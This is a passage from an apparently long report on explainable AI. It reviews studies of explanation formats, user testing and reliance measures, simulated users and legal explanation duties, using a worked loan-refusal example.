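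A rule for a visual puzzle, such as "each row gains one dot", should also be checkable, but comparing it with nine panels of shapes may take nearly as much effort as solving the puzzle. The quality of the explanations may also explain part of the difference, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote those for the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 wrote those for the LSAT. Designers should not assume that a format that worked for text will work for pictures.

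### Concepts and cases

Experts find it easier to check an explanation that uses their own concepts. A *concept bottleneck* model estimates such concepts first and then bases its answer on them. For example, a model for skin images might first estimate how irregular a mole's border is, and a dermatologist can check that estimate against the image. In one of the more reliable studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 46 clinicians at six hospitals used concept-based explanations of pregnancy ultrasound scans. They judged the outlines of anatomical structures useful in 72.4% of cases, but this doesn't show that they caught more errors.

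The main drawback is that experts usually have to label the concepts in the training images. The explanation also covers only the concepts they thought of. If a model uses a mark left by one hospital's scanner, a list of anatomical structures will not reveal it.

People don't need special vocabulary to understand explanations that show similar cases. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study in which example-based explanations raised clinicians' accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. They also describe a comparison with 118 participants who were not medical experts, in which images altered to change the model's answer did better than two attribution methods on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Similar cases help when people can see the relevant difference, which people in the experiment with dog breeds could not.

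### Contrasts aimed at a likely mistake

Most explanations give the reasons for the AI's answer without addressing what the user was thinking. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tried to predict the user's answer and explain only how the AI's answer differed from it. In their software for recommending exercises, one model chose an exercise and another predicted what an average person would choose. A third component identified how the two choices differed, and a language model put the differences into words.

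The 628 participants received either no AI help, an ordinary explanation, or one of three contrasts. The contrasts compared the AI's choice with the predicted human choice, a random alternative, or the choice the participant had just made. People who saw the predicted contrast improved their skill at the task significantly more than those who saw ordinary explanations, and their decisions were no less accurate. They also seemed to learn more than people who saw the random contrast, but this difference was only marginally significant.

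Asking people for their actual choice first led to similar accuracy and learning as predicting it, but people felt less competent, less in control and less connected to the AI. Prediction saves users a step they dislike, though the designer has to collect human answers to train the second model. That model will sometimes predict the wrong misconception, and an explanation that corrects a mistake the user never made could confuse them. The experiment measured only short-term learning.

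Lenders can already predict one misconception, that a minus sign is advice, and can answer it without building a model of their applicants.

### How much to tell

Designers often shorten an explanation to keep it readable. Kulesza and colleagues tested the drawbacks of this by separating two ways of simplifying. *Soundness* is how truthful each part of an explanation is, so replacing a model's real rules with a simpler approximation reduces it. *Completeness* is how much of the system the explanation describes, and it falls when designers leave out some of the rules.

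The system recommended songs by finding people with similar taste, picking artists they listened to, and using 100 decision trees to choose songs by those artists. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight recommendations while reading explanations on paper. The soundest version showed some of the actual trees, and the least sound replaced them with a rule about a single feature. The more complete versions showed more of the similar listeners and added an overview of the whole process.

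Three of the four best mental-model scores came from people whose explanations were both highly sound and highly complete. People with sound but incomplete explanations had some of the worst scores; they concentrated on the complicated trees and had little to connect them to. People with complete but unsound explanations found the effort most worthwhile but trusted the explanations least. One of them could not understand why the sheet "keeps going back to" loudness. With four or five people in each group, these results are suggestive at best, but they count against the assumption that the shortest explanation is the safest.

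Everyone in the study had a full list of the system's inputs, but at some point each of them thought it used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice. One person had read the list several times and still asked whether the computer considered the lyrics. An applicant who sees "income, missed payments, open loans" may likewise believe that job title counted, so it is safer to say that it did not.

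The sessions lasted up to two hours, longer than most loan applicants would spend. Kulesza and colleagues suggest starting with the concrete case and offering the overview on request. People seldom looked at the overview, but half of those who used it later described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet.

### Asking for the user's judgement first

A designer can also change when or whether people see the AI's answer. *Cognitive forcing* interrupts people who would otherwise accept advice quickly, so that they think about the problem themselves. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists serve a similar purpose. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes four versions. The software can ask for a decision before showing the AI's answer, show the answer only on request, make people wait 30 seconds for it, or show an explanation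 without the answer.

These methods reduce over-reliance more dependably than explanations do, at least in experiments with one-off decisions. However, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing methods did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The methods failed particularly with people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the people a designer most hopes to influence. Experts can instead rely too little on AI. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who judged first were less likely to use the AI's advice, even though it was more accurate.

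Asking people to answer before they see an AI's suggestion does not ensure that they read its explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. People gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then gave a final answer. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who saw it did not follow it.

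People had little reason to read on, because the instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. They generally took about half as long over the second decision when the AI agreed with them. Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, just below the AI's 73%. A detailed explanation is probably worth the space when the AI disagrees with the user, since people paid more attention to those cases. But when a person and an AI make the same mistake, neither the person's first judgement nor the explanation is likely to reveal it.

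### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes *evaluative AI*, in which the software gives evidence for and against each option and leaves the choice to the person. A loan officer would see evidence that the applicant will repay and evidence that they won't, instead of a recommendation to refuse the loan.

Le and colleagues calculate this with the *weight of evidence*. For a fact *x* and a hypothesis *h*, it is

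weight = log [P(*x* if *h* is true) / P(*x* if *h* is false)]

Suppose that 10% of borrowers who repaid had two missed payments when they applied, compared with 30% of those who defaulted. Two missed payments therefore have a weight for repayment of ln(0.10/0.30) = −1.10. If 60% of those who repaid and 40% of those who defaulted had a steady income, its weight is ln(0.60/0.40) = +0.41. The total is −0.69, so the two facts together halve the odds of repayment. Adding the weights assumes that the facts are independent within each group. If people with unsteady incomes also miss more payments, the sum partly counts the same evidence twice.

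In two experiments, Le and colleagues asked people to judge whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. People who saw evidence for all three possibilities decided more accurately than those who saw the AI's prediction with evidence for that prediction alone. They also agreed with fewer of the AI's wrong predictions, but with slightly fewer of its correct ones too.

Benk and Miller (2026) reported less encouraging results from a later experiment in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. They gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. The AI was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly among people who explored evidence, people who received recommendations and people who had no AI. Those who explored evidence took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who received a plain recommendation.

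The designs affected how much evidence people required before accepting a theme. Benk and Miller measured this threshold as *c* = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)], where *H* is the share of real themes that a person accepts, *F* is the share of false ones, and *Z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A higher *c* means that a person requires more evidence. The threshold was about 1.16 without AI. It was 0.19 lower with a recommendation and 0.34 lower with a recommendation and explanation, but not significantly lower when people explored evidence without a recommendation.

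Benk and Miller treat the lower thresholds as a hidden bias. Whether they do harm depends on how serious each kind of error is. Someone who accepts 40% of real themes and 2% of false ones has a threshold of 1.15. Lowering it by 0.34, while staying equally good at telling real themes from false ones, would mean accepting about 54% of real themes and 4% of false ones. This is probably an improvement in a word puzzle, but in Benk and Miller's example of a forensic analyst naming suspects, twice as many false accusations could be unacceptable.

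Evaluative AI looks most promising for professionals who have time to weigh several possibilities and for whom one kind of error is especially serious. Miller accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions at scale. Working tools exist, such as *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024), which sets out evidence for and against several skin cancer diagnoses. But *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) still describes the formal groundwork as a long-term research agenda.

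### Letting users change things

People may learn more about a model if they can experiment with it. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier comparisons were often unfair because the interactive version also gave people more information. They gave 64 non-experts equivalent information and let them all generate as many new counterfactuals as they liked. One group could also choose which features to exclude and how much each should count. The software varied these settings at random for a second group and kept them fixed for a third.

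The groups explored differently but scored equally well on an objective test of their understanding of the model. Those with the most control reported the most mental effort and frustration, and those with fixed settings believed they understood the model best. With about 21 people in each group, the study could have been too small to detect a modest benefit, but adding sliders is not a dependable way to teach people how a model works. Beginners may not yet have a question they could use a slider to answer.

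These controls changed only the explanation, but people have a better reason to learn about a model when they can correct it. Kulesza and colleagues report that in their earlier work, people controlled a music recommender better as their mental models improved, though a human instructor had taught them. Kulesza and colleagues also cite a study in which people who had no control over a system's reasoning took very little interest in explanations of any kind.

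A lender can let applicants correct wrong facts about themselves and see a new score. Applicants can also verify these facts better than anyone else, but the lender can't let them decide how much their missed payments count.

### Stating the limits and answering the question

A warning about what an attribution chart does not show may not prevent misunderstanding. The chart leaves out so much that a full list of its limits would be too long to read, and a short list may miss the mistake a particular reader is about to make. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, suggest pairing each explanation with a second one that fills the gap most likely to mislead. The second should add new information, perhaps at a different level of detail, with little repetition but enough in common with the first for people to connect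 them.

In the researchers' example, an attribution chart shows cholesterol as the largest contributor to a person's predicted risk of a heart attack, and a counterfactual shows that smaller changes in blood pressure and exercise would together lower the prediction. Each explanation is meant to keep users from misreading the other. The researchers had not tested such pairs on users, and the dashboard in their later credit-card interviews did not reliably correct misreadings.

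After those interviews, Xuan and colleagues built Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that responds directly to the mistake. It draws on research into *refutation texts*, which state a common misconception, explain why it is wrong and give the correct account. Readers revise their beliefs more successfully when they get the refutation and the correct account together.

Suppose an applicant looking at an ICE curve asks which fact mattered most. A language model, GPT-5.1, first identifies what the applicant wants to know. It then consults a short description, written by the researchers, of what ICE curves are for, how the software makes them and what they can't show. The chatbot explains that the curve can't rank the facts because it varies one fact and holds the rest fixed. It shows an attribution chart instead and explains why that chart answers the question. As in the interviews, ordinary software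 does the calculations.

The experiment had 316 participants, most of whom knew little about AI. Half saw attribution charts and half saw ICE curves. Within each half, one group saw the explanation with a brief note on what it showed. A second group used a chatbot that pointed out unsupported conclusions but did not offer another explanation. A third group used the full Navigator. People in the chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants.

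Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The explanation gave enough information to answer four of them. For the other six, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Correct answers | Explanation and note | Chatbot stating limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, settled questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Attribution, open questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
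| ICE curves, open questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

On the open questions, scores were higher with the full Navigator than with the note, by 37 percentage points for attribution and 44 for ICE curves. They were also 16 and 26 points higher than with the chatbot that only stated limits, and all four differences were statistically significant. On the settled questions about ICE curves, scores were 13 points higher with the full Navigator than with the note. This result matters because people who answered "cannot tell" to everything would have scored well on the open questions but badly on the settled ones.

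The published totals for all ten questions are less reliable. For attribution, Xuan and colleagues report 49.3% with the note and 76.0% with the Navigator, but the figures in the table work out to about 44% and 72%. Both pairs show a large improvement with the Navigator.

The Navigator had some advantages besides its method. People in the chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others. Their instructions told them to find out what the explanation could and could not show, and suggested questions close to those in the test. No group had a chatbot that supplied the right explanation without correcting the mistake. The interviews suggest that this would have worked less well, but nine interviews cannot replace a comparison group. The test came straight after the conversation, so the study did not measure how long the improvement lasts.

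People who used the chatbot that only stated the limits with the attribution chart rated the chart as less detailed than people who had no chatbot, perhaps because they had just learned what was missing. Those who used the full Navigator did not rate the chart as less detailed, and they rated their chatbot as more useful. People clearly wanted the missing answers, since 77.5% of their questions went beyond the explanation on the screen.

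The system is not ready to advise applicants unsupervised. The researchers checked 100 questions and found that it had chosen an appropriate tool for 83. A correct calculation that answers the wrong question can mislead as badly as an invented number. Even with the full Navigator, people missed more than a third of the open questions.

### A loan refusal, before and after

Suppose the invented lender's model uses only missed payments, open loans and income, and adds up points for each. An applicant with two missed payments and one open loan scores 31. The lender's first draft is a typical attribution chart:

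> **Your application was declined. Your score: 31**
>
> What affected your score:
>
> Missed payments: −12
>
> Open loans: −3
>
> Income: +1

The applicant can't check any of this. The screen gives neither the pass mark nor the facts on file, and −3 for open loans looks like advice. A redesigned screen could read:

An explanation of a refused application can let the applicant check the facts behind the decision and see what would have changed it. For example, a notice might show that the applicant scored 31 against a pass mark of 50, and list the only three facts the model used: two missed payments in the past 12 months (March and June), one open loan and a yearly income of £25,000. It also states that the model did not use the applicant's job title or address. The applicant can select a wrong fact to correct it, and the organisation will check the correction and score the application again.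 The notice also shows that with no missed payments in the past 12 months and the same loans and income, the applicant would have scored 52 and passed, though other changes might also have been enough. To test another change, the applicant can choose a fact and a new value and see what the score would have been. An optional section shows which facts mattered most. Compared with the average applicant, this one lost 12 points for missed payments and 3 for open loans, and gained 1 for income. These points do not show whether a number should go up or down, but the applicant can find out by testing new values.

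The facts come first because the applicant can verify them, using the dates to look up the two payments. The sentence about job title is there to correct a belief that applicants might still hold after reading a list of inputs. The counterfactual comes next because most refused applicants presumably want to know how to pass. The attribution figures appear only on request, with a warning about one mistake.

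Some applicants will still misread the −3. If one asks the lender's chatbot whether to take out another loan because of it, the chatbot should respond to the mistake before giving the new score:

> The −3 compares you with other applicants and doesn't measure the effect of having another loan. We ran the model again with two open loans instead of one, and your score would have been 41, still below 50. Your missed payments made the larger difference.

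The 41 should come from the lender's ordinary software, not the language model. For a model that used more facts, the software would also have to update any other facts that a new loan changes.

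## Testing whether an explanation worked

To find out whether a redesigned refusal notice works, a lender has to give people questions or decisions that have right answers. Asking applicants if they like the notice doesn't measure this. The questions depend on the reader. A refused applicant needs to know how the model would treat a changed application, while a loan officer needs to notice when the model's advice is wrong. It makes sense to start with quick checks of the wording and finish with real decisions, because someone who misread the explanation can fail every later test for that reason alone.

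### From reading the screen to making a decision

A comprehension test checks only whether people can read the notice. It asks for facts that are on the notice, such as the pass mark or the number of missed payments on file. Wrong answers point to bad wording or layout, and testing a handful of people is usually enough to find the worst problems.

Researchers also use such questions to screen participants. After a study of 20 students, Bin Rawshan and colleagues ran an online experiment on 335 people, excluding 165 others who had failed a comprehension check. Excluding them makes the results easier to interpret, but the results then describe only the two-thirds of recruits who understood the display. A lender can't exclude applicants, so it should include the people who fail the check in its results.

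The next questions should be ones that can't be answered from the notice, with "cannot tell from this" among the possible answers. For example, the tester could show the −3 for open loans and ask whether a second loan would raise the score. The tester should mix in questions that can be answered from the notice, as Xuan and colleagues did, and report the two scores separately. It also helps to ask applicants what they would do next before showing them any options. A good score shows that people can recognise a gap when somebody points to it, but they may still overlook it when reading the notice at home.

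Forward simulation tests whether people have learned how the model behaves by asking them to predict its decisions on new applicants. The tester has to make sure the display doesn't give the answer away. In Bin Rawshan's experiment, people who saw attribution charts could predict the decision by adding up the bars, without knowing anything about the model, so the researchers also tested everyone without explanations. In that test, people who had practised with explanations generally still did better than people who had never seen any. They had learned something about the model, though many had stopped estimating and adding up contributions and went back to watching a few measurements.

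A refused applicant needs to find a change that would reverse the decision. *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested how well 340 people could predict a model's answer and how well they could change it. They studied the model through a list of weights, a decision tree or both. Across 27,600 trials, people were worse at changing the answer than at predicting it. The weights helped more with a model that judged wines, where the measurements had roughly linear effects, and the tree helped more with mushrooms, where the pattern was less regular. People also found the tree much harder to use from memory than with it in front of them. A lender that wants applicants to know how to pass should therefore test whether they can find a change that would reverse a refusal.

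None of these tests measures whether people will make better decisions. To measure that, a lender has to have loan officers decide on realistic applications while seeing the model's advice, some of which must be wrong. The lender needs cases with known outcomes, but it knows who repaid only among the applicants it accepted, so results from past loans may not apply well to people like those it turned down.

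### Why stand-in tasks and ratings mislead

Testing explanations on realistic decisions is expensive, so researchers often stop at forward simulation or ask people which explanation they trust. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) examined whether these shortcuts give the same result as realistic decisions. Participants saw photographs of 24 meals. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, judged whether fat made up more than a given share of each meal's nutrients. It explained its answers with either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

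In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people judged the meals for themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's answer with each kind of explanation in turn.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: trusted this version more | 58% | 42% |
| Judging the meal: trusted this version more | 35% | 65% |
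| Judging the meal: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judging the meal: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction task did not reveal that the two explanations would differ in practice. People trusted the ingredient list less than the other explanation in that task, but more when they judged meals, which left them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Explanations still helped overall. People who saw them were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people who saw only the AI's answer and 46% for people without AI, although those two comparison groups had only 19 and 18 people. Repeating both experiments produced the same main results.

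People have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer from it, but they can judge a meal without reading the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that many participants found the ingredient lists tiring to check and accepted the AI's answer. When 11 other people judged meals while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, as people in the prediction task had. Talking about the explanations probably made them study the explanations more closely than usual. A sample of 11 is too small to establish this, but it is a reason to have participants think aloud when looking for confusing wording and work silently when measuring reliance.

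Ratings also failed in a study designed around academic peer review, where editors match papers to suitable reviewers. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, gave 271 people a simpler version of the task. Each person read a short summary and chose which of three news articles it described, using a model's similarity score for each article. On the hard questions, the articles shared a topic and differed only in small details, and the highest-scoring article was right only a third of the time.

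| What people saw besides the scores | Correct on hard questions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.6% |
| SHAP highlights | 35.2% |
| Key sentences picked by summarising software | 36.7% |
| Sentences similar in meaning to those in the summary | 58.6% |

Most people in every group with highlights said the highlights were helpful, including those who did worse with them. In a question about a volcano in Chile, the detail that identified the right article was a rise in river levels. The SHAP highlights, which showed what had raised or lowered the similarity score, did not make this detail visible. People needed to know how the articles differed, which an accurate account of the score may not include.

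Researchers still often test explanations by asking people to rate them. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a review of 229 studies, found that researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it, and rarely use standard questionnaires. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) proposes a 14-item checklist on which clinicians rate how relevant, coherent and actionable an explanation is. Coherence here means agreement with what clinicians already believe, so a heatmap that revealed a model's use of bone density to guess a patient's age would score lower on coherence than a plausible one that hid it. Other items require developers to look for bias, but none of the 14 measures whether clinicians' decisions improved.

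Ratings are still useful for finding out whether people would choose to use an explanation, since one that everybody dislikes is unlikely to help.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

Even a test with real decisions can mislead if it reports only the share of decisions people got right. Suppose a model recommends approving or refusing each of 100 loans and is right about 80. Because there are only two options, an officer who rejects a wrong recommendation makes the right decision.

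| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 68 (85%) | 76 (95%) |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 10 (50%) | 4 (20%) |
| Correct decisions | 78% | 80% |
| Correct decisions if the model is right 60% of the time | 71% | 65% |

Accuracy rises by two points, but officers now catch only a fifth of the model's mistakes, down from half. They would also get 80% right if they accepted all the advice without reading the applications.

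The last row assumes that the model gets worse, perhaps because the economy changes, and that officers keep their habits. They would judge 71 loans correctly without explanations (0.85 × 60 + 0.50 × 40) and 65 with them (0.95 × 60 + 0.20 × 40). At these rates, the explanations improve accuracy only if the model is right more than 75% of the time.

Part of the change is that officers agree more often, accepting 92 recommendations out of 100 compared with 78 before. But they have also become worse at telling good advice from bad. The tester can measure this by calculating *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of right advice they accept, *F* is the share of wrong advice they accept, and *Z* is the conversion that Benk and Miller used. The result falls from 1.04 to 0.80.

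In an experiment reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations from a language model made people rely on the AI more, largely in cases where it was wrong, and overall accuracy hardly changed. This result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirming. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it split its advice into parts. But there was no evidence that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

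Explanations can also make people too sceptical. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, 126 people classified images with an AI that gave confidence scores. Adding explanations made people better at keeping their own right answers when the AI was wrong, but less likely to switch to the AI's answer when their own was wrong. If the study had measured only over-reliance, the explanations would have appeared to help.

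To measure switching, the researcher has to know what people would have answered alone. An officer who approves a loan that the model also recommends may have ignored the model. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, 20 of which recorded a decision before and after the advice. In one experiment, Cohen and colleagues also revealed the AI's answer and its explanation in separate steps to measure the effect of each. But asking for a first answer is itself a form of cognitive forcing, so the final test should follow the order in which people will work.

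### Understanding the model and catching its errors

People can learn to predict a model and still miss its mistakes. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) explains this by separating three things a person might understand. A loan officer might know which applicants will repay (the task), which applicants the model will accept (the model), or where the model is wrong (the model's errors). Forward simulation measures understanding of the model. Decisions made with the model's advice on screen measure the other two together, because when there are only two options, anyone who knows the advice is wrong also knows the right answer.

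Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic with a model's help. Highlighting the word "basketball" can teach the alien that the model links this string of characters with the sports label. But it can't show the alien whether the label is correct, because the alien doesn't know what basketball is.

Their proof generalises this. Software calculates an explanation from the model alone, so once people have seen the model's answer, the explanation adds no information about the outside world. It can improve their understanding of the task or the model's errors only if it connects with something they already know. An officer may know that a crease in a payslip is irrelevant, or that missed payments should lower a score. An explanation that conflicts with this knowledge gives the officer a reason to doubt the advice.

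The theorem is about yes-or-no judgements, and I would be wary of applying it more widely. Suppose the pass mark is 50, and the model refuses one applicant with a score of 49 and another with a score of 5. If it knew that models tend to make mistakes near the pass mark, even the alien might guess that the refusal at 49 is more likely to be wrong. It could then choose which refusal to check first, even though it couldn't say that either was wrong.

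Chen and colleagues tested the role of people's own knowledge by asking 242 people to judge, from age and education, whether someone earned more than $50,000. A simulated model gave its answer and highlighted one of the two facts as more important. People who saw only the labels "feature A" and "feature B" agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for people who saw the real names. The experiment shows that people without relevant knowledge defer more to the model. It is not evidence about accuracy, because the model's answers were often designed to contradict common sense.

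Seventy of the participants believed that income rose with both education and age, and that education mattered more. They agreed with the model 90.7% of the time when its explanation fitted these beliefs, and 83.6% of the time when it gave the same answers with an explanation that did not. The explanation therefore affected how often they agreed, but the answer had a much larger effect.

A better explanation for a loan officer might include the model's past errors. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting how accurate the model has been when a particular feature was important. For example, the lender could tell the officer that the model is right only 65% of the time when its decision depends mainly on self-employment income. An attribution chart can't supply that figure, because calculating it requires knowing which borrowers repaid. A tester should also record what officers know beforehand,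 since an explanation that helps experienced staff may not help trainees.

### Comparison groups and numbers

The apparent benefit of an explanation depends heavily on whether the comparison group also gets the AI's advice. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. People given an AI's advice with an explanation outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but outperformed people given only the advice by just 0.09. If scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, these gains are about five points and one point, so most of the benefit comes from the advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a broader analysis, found that people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.64 standard deviations, but that on average the combination did not outperform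 the better of the two working alone.

Even the 0.09 gain may be an overestimate. Studies with a low risk of bias found a gain of 0.05, which could easily be due to chance, while those with a high risk of bias reported 0.28. Attribution, counterfactual and example-based explanations did not differ significantly.

Most of the explanations tested so far seem to have made a similarly small difference. Without five unusual results out of 68, the average effect was 0.10 and there was little variation left to explain, although Haag describes the effects as highly dependent on the setting. The analysis covers only accuracy at choosing between options. It excludes forward simulation, and an average would not show people catching fewer errors, as in the loan example.

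A lender's test therefore needs a group of officers who see the model's advice without an explanation, and ideally another group who work without the model. A further group should see a meaningless explanation, such as one with the contributions shuffled among the facts. If the meaningless explanation helps as much as the real one, the benefit came from something other than the real one's content, such as the extra time spent on the case. Heatmaps made without the classifier have sometimes done about as well as genuine ones. The lender should test meaningless explanations only on past cases, since it would be wrong to send a real applicant false reasons. It should also try a simpler aid that doesn't explain the model, as Kim and colleagues did when they highlighted similar sentences.

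Test participants should be the people who will use the explanation, but 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review relied on novices. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment at the financial company Feedzai, in which professional fraud analysts judged real online purchases. The analysts did no better with explanations from LIME, SHAP or a method for explaining decision trees than with the model's score alone. Such studies are hard to arrange. In this one, the analysts had to take time away from their normal work.

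Small effects also require a great many people. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

participants. This comes to 58 people for a difference of 0.52 and about 1,940 for a difference of 0.09. Giving each person more cases helps, because it makes their individual score less noisy.

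A lender can test an explanation with far fewer decisions if it measures how often officers reject wrong advice instead of how accurate they are overall. In the loan example, detecting the rise in accuracy from 78% to 80% would take about 6,500 decisions per group. Detecting the fall from 50% to 20% in the share of wrong advice that officers reject would take about 36 decisions on wrong advice per group, or 180 loans if the model is wrong about one time in five. Both estimates assume that the decisions are independent, but decisions by the same officer tend to be alike, so a real test would need more.

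### Simulated users

To reduce the cost, researchers have begun to simulate users. CoAX, the model that Bin Rawshan and colleagues built from the strategies of their 20 students, imitates people who are predicting an AI's answer. A simulated person remembers practice cases and judges a new case by its resemblance to them. Each remembered case counts in proportion to

e^(−α*d*) / √*t*

where *d* is how different the two cases are, α is how much the person cares about differences, and *t* is the time since they saw the old case. A case from four times as long ago therefore counts half as much, and the oldest drop out altogether. Depending on the strategy, the simulated person compares only a few features or adds up their contributions.

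The researchers adjusted CoAX to each of the 335 participants and compared it with ordinary machine-learning programs. For people using attribution charts, CoAX gave their actual answers a typical probability of 73%, compared with 65% for the best other program and 50% for a coin toss. But CoAX also has more adjustable settings, which make a close fit easier. On a measure that penalises extra settings, it did worse on these charts than two of the simpler programs, scoring 25.7 against their 21.3 and 22.3 (lower is better). It still did slightly better than the other programs for people who saw unsigned importance scores or no explanation.

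The average accuracy of simulated groups closely matched that of real groups, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99. But the researchers took the simulated people's settings from the same participants, so this doesn't show that CoAX could predict how people would respond to a new kind of explanation. About 14% of participants were best described as guessing at random.

CoXAM, the model in *Rules or Weights?*, also simulates how people choose a strategy when they weigh the chance of being right against the time it takes. It fitted the answers of the 340 participants better than the machine-learning programs did, and it reproduced most of the main findings, including that people found it difficult to reverse a decision and to remember a decision tree. Its strategies came from interviews with 24 students, and the wines and mushrooms had only six features each.

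Chen and Talwalkar describe a different kind of simulation, SimEvals, in which a program learns to make the decision from the same information people would see. If the program does no better with an explanation than without one, the explanation probably contains little that would help. In the fraud study, the SimEvals results agreed with those from the real analysts. But a program may use details that no person would notice, so a good result shows only that the explanation contains useful information.

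A lender with six draft notices could use such tools to drop the weakest before recruiting participants. It would still have to test the rest on people, as Bin Rawshan and colleagues advise. Neither CoAX nor CoXAM covers trust or the decision to accept advice, and a simulated applicant can make only the mistakes that researchers have already seen and built into it.

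## Meeting a legal duty to explain

A lender can comply with the law and still leave its applicants confused. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the newer AI Act give people rights to an explanation. Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, now under Regulation B.

The table shows whether a lender could comply by providing only an attribution chart, the model's formula or a single counterfactual. The EU's highest court has addressed the formula and the counterfactual under the GDPR. The other entries are interpretations of the legal texts, and a court could disagree with them.

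| Rule | Who receives the explanation | Attribution chart | Formula | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Applicant | Doubtful | No | Possibly |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Applicant | Doubtful | Unlikely | Only with an account of the AI's role |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Lender and its loan officers | Only with instructions for reading it | Unlikely | Only with instructions for reading it |
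| US Regulation B | Applicant | Only if turned into stated reasons | No | Only if it names the main reasons |

None of these rules requires evidence that the recipient understood the explanation.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision about them that has legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing an online credit application. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, until the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

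The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had weighted certain facts about her equally. The information it sent suggested her credit was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite.

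An expert appointed by a Vienna court recommended that CK receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people would get the same value. But the Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. Even if its model is complicated, the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used.

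The Court added that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual, which Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017 partly with the GDPR in mind. But the Court left the decision to the Vienna court, and one counterfactual might not be enough. If the invented lender told its applicant only that they would have passed if they had missed no payments, the applicant would not learn that the model also used income and open loans. The redesigned notice in the earlier example lists all three facts and lets the applicant test other values, so it has a better chance of complying.

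The ruling does not mention attribution charts. A labelled chart identifies the data used, but a lender would have to argue that an ordinary applicant would understand "Open loans: −3". The interviews in which people took minus signs as advice would be evidence against that.

The words "actually applied" also make faithfulness a legal requirement. An explanation that misdescribes the model would not comply, however clear or reasonable it seems. Dun & Bradstreet therefore has to explain how it reached the assessment behind the refusal, and why that assessment differed from the result it gave CK.

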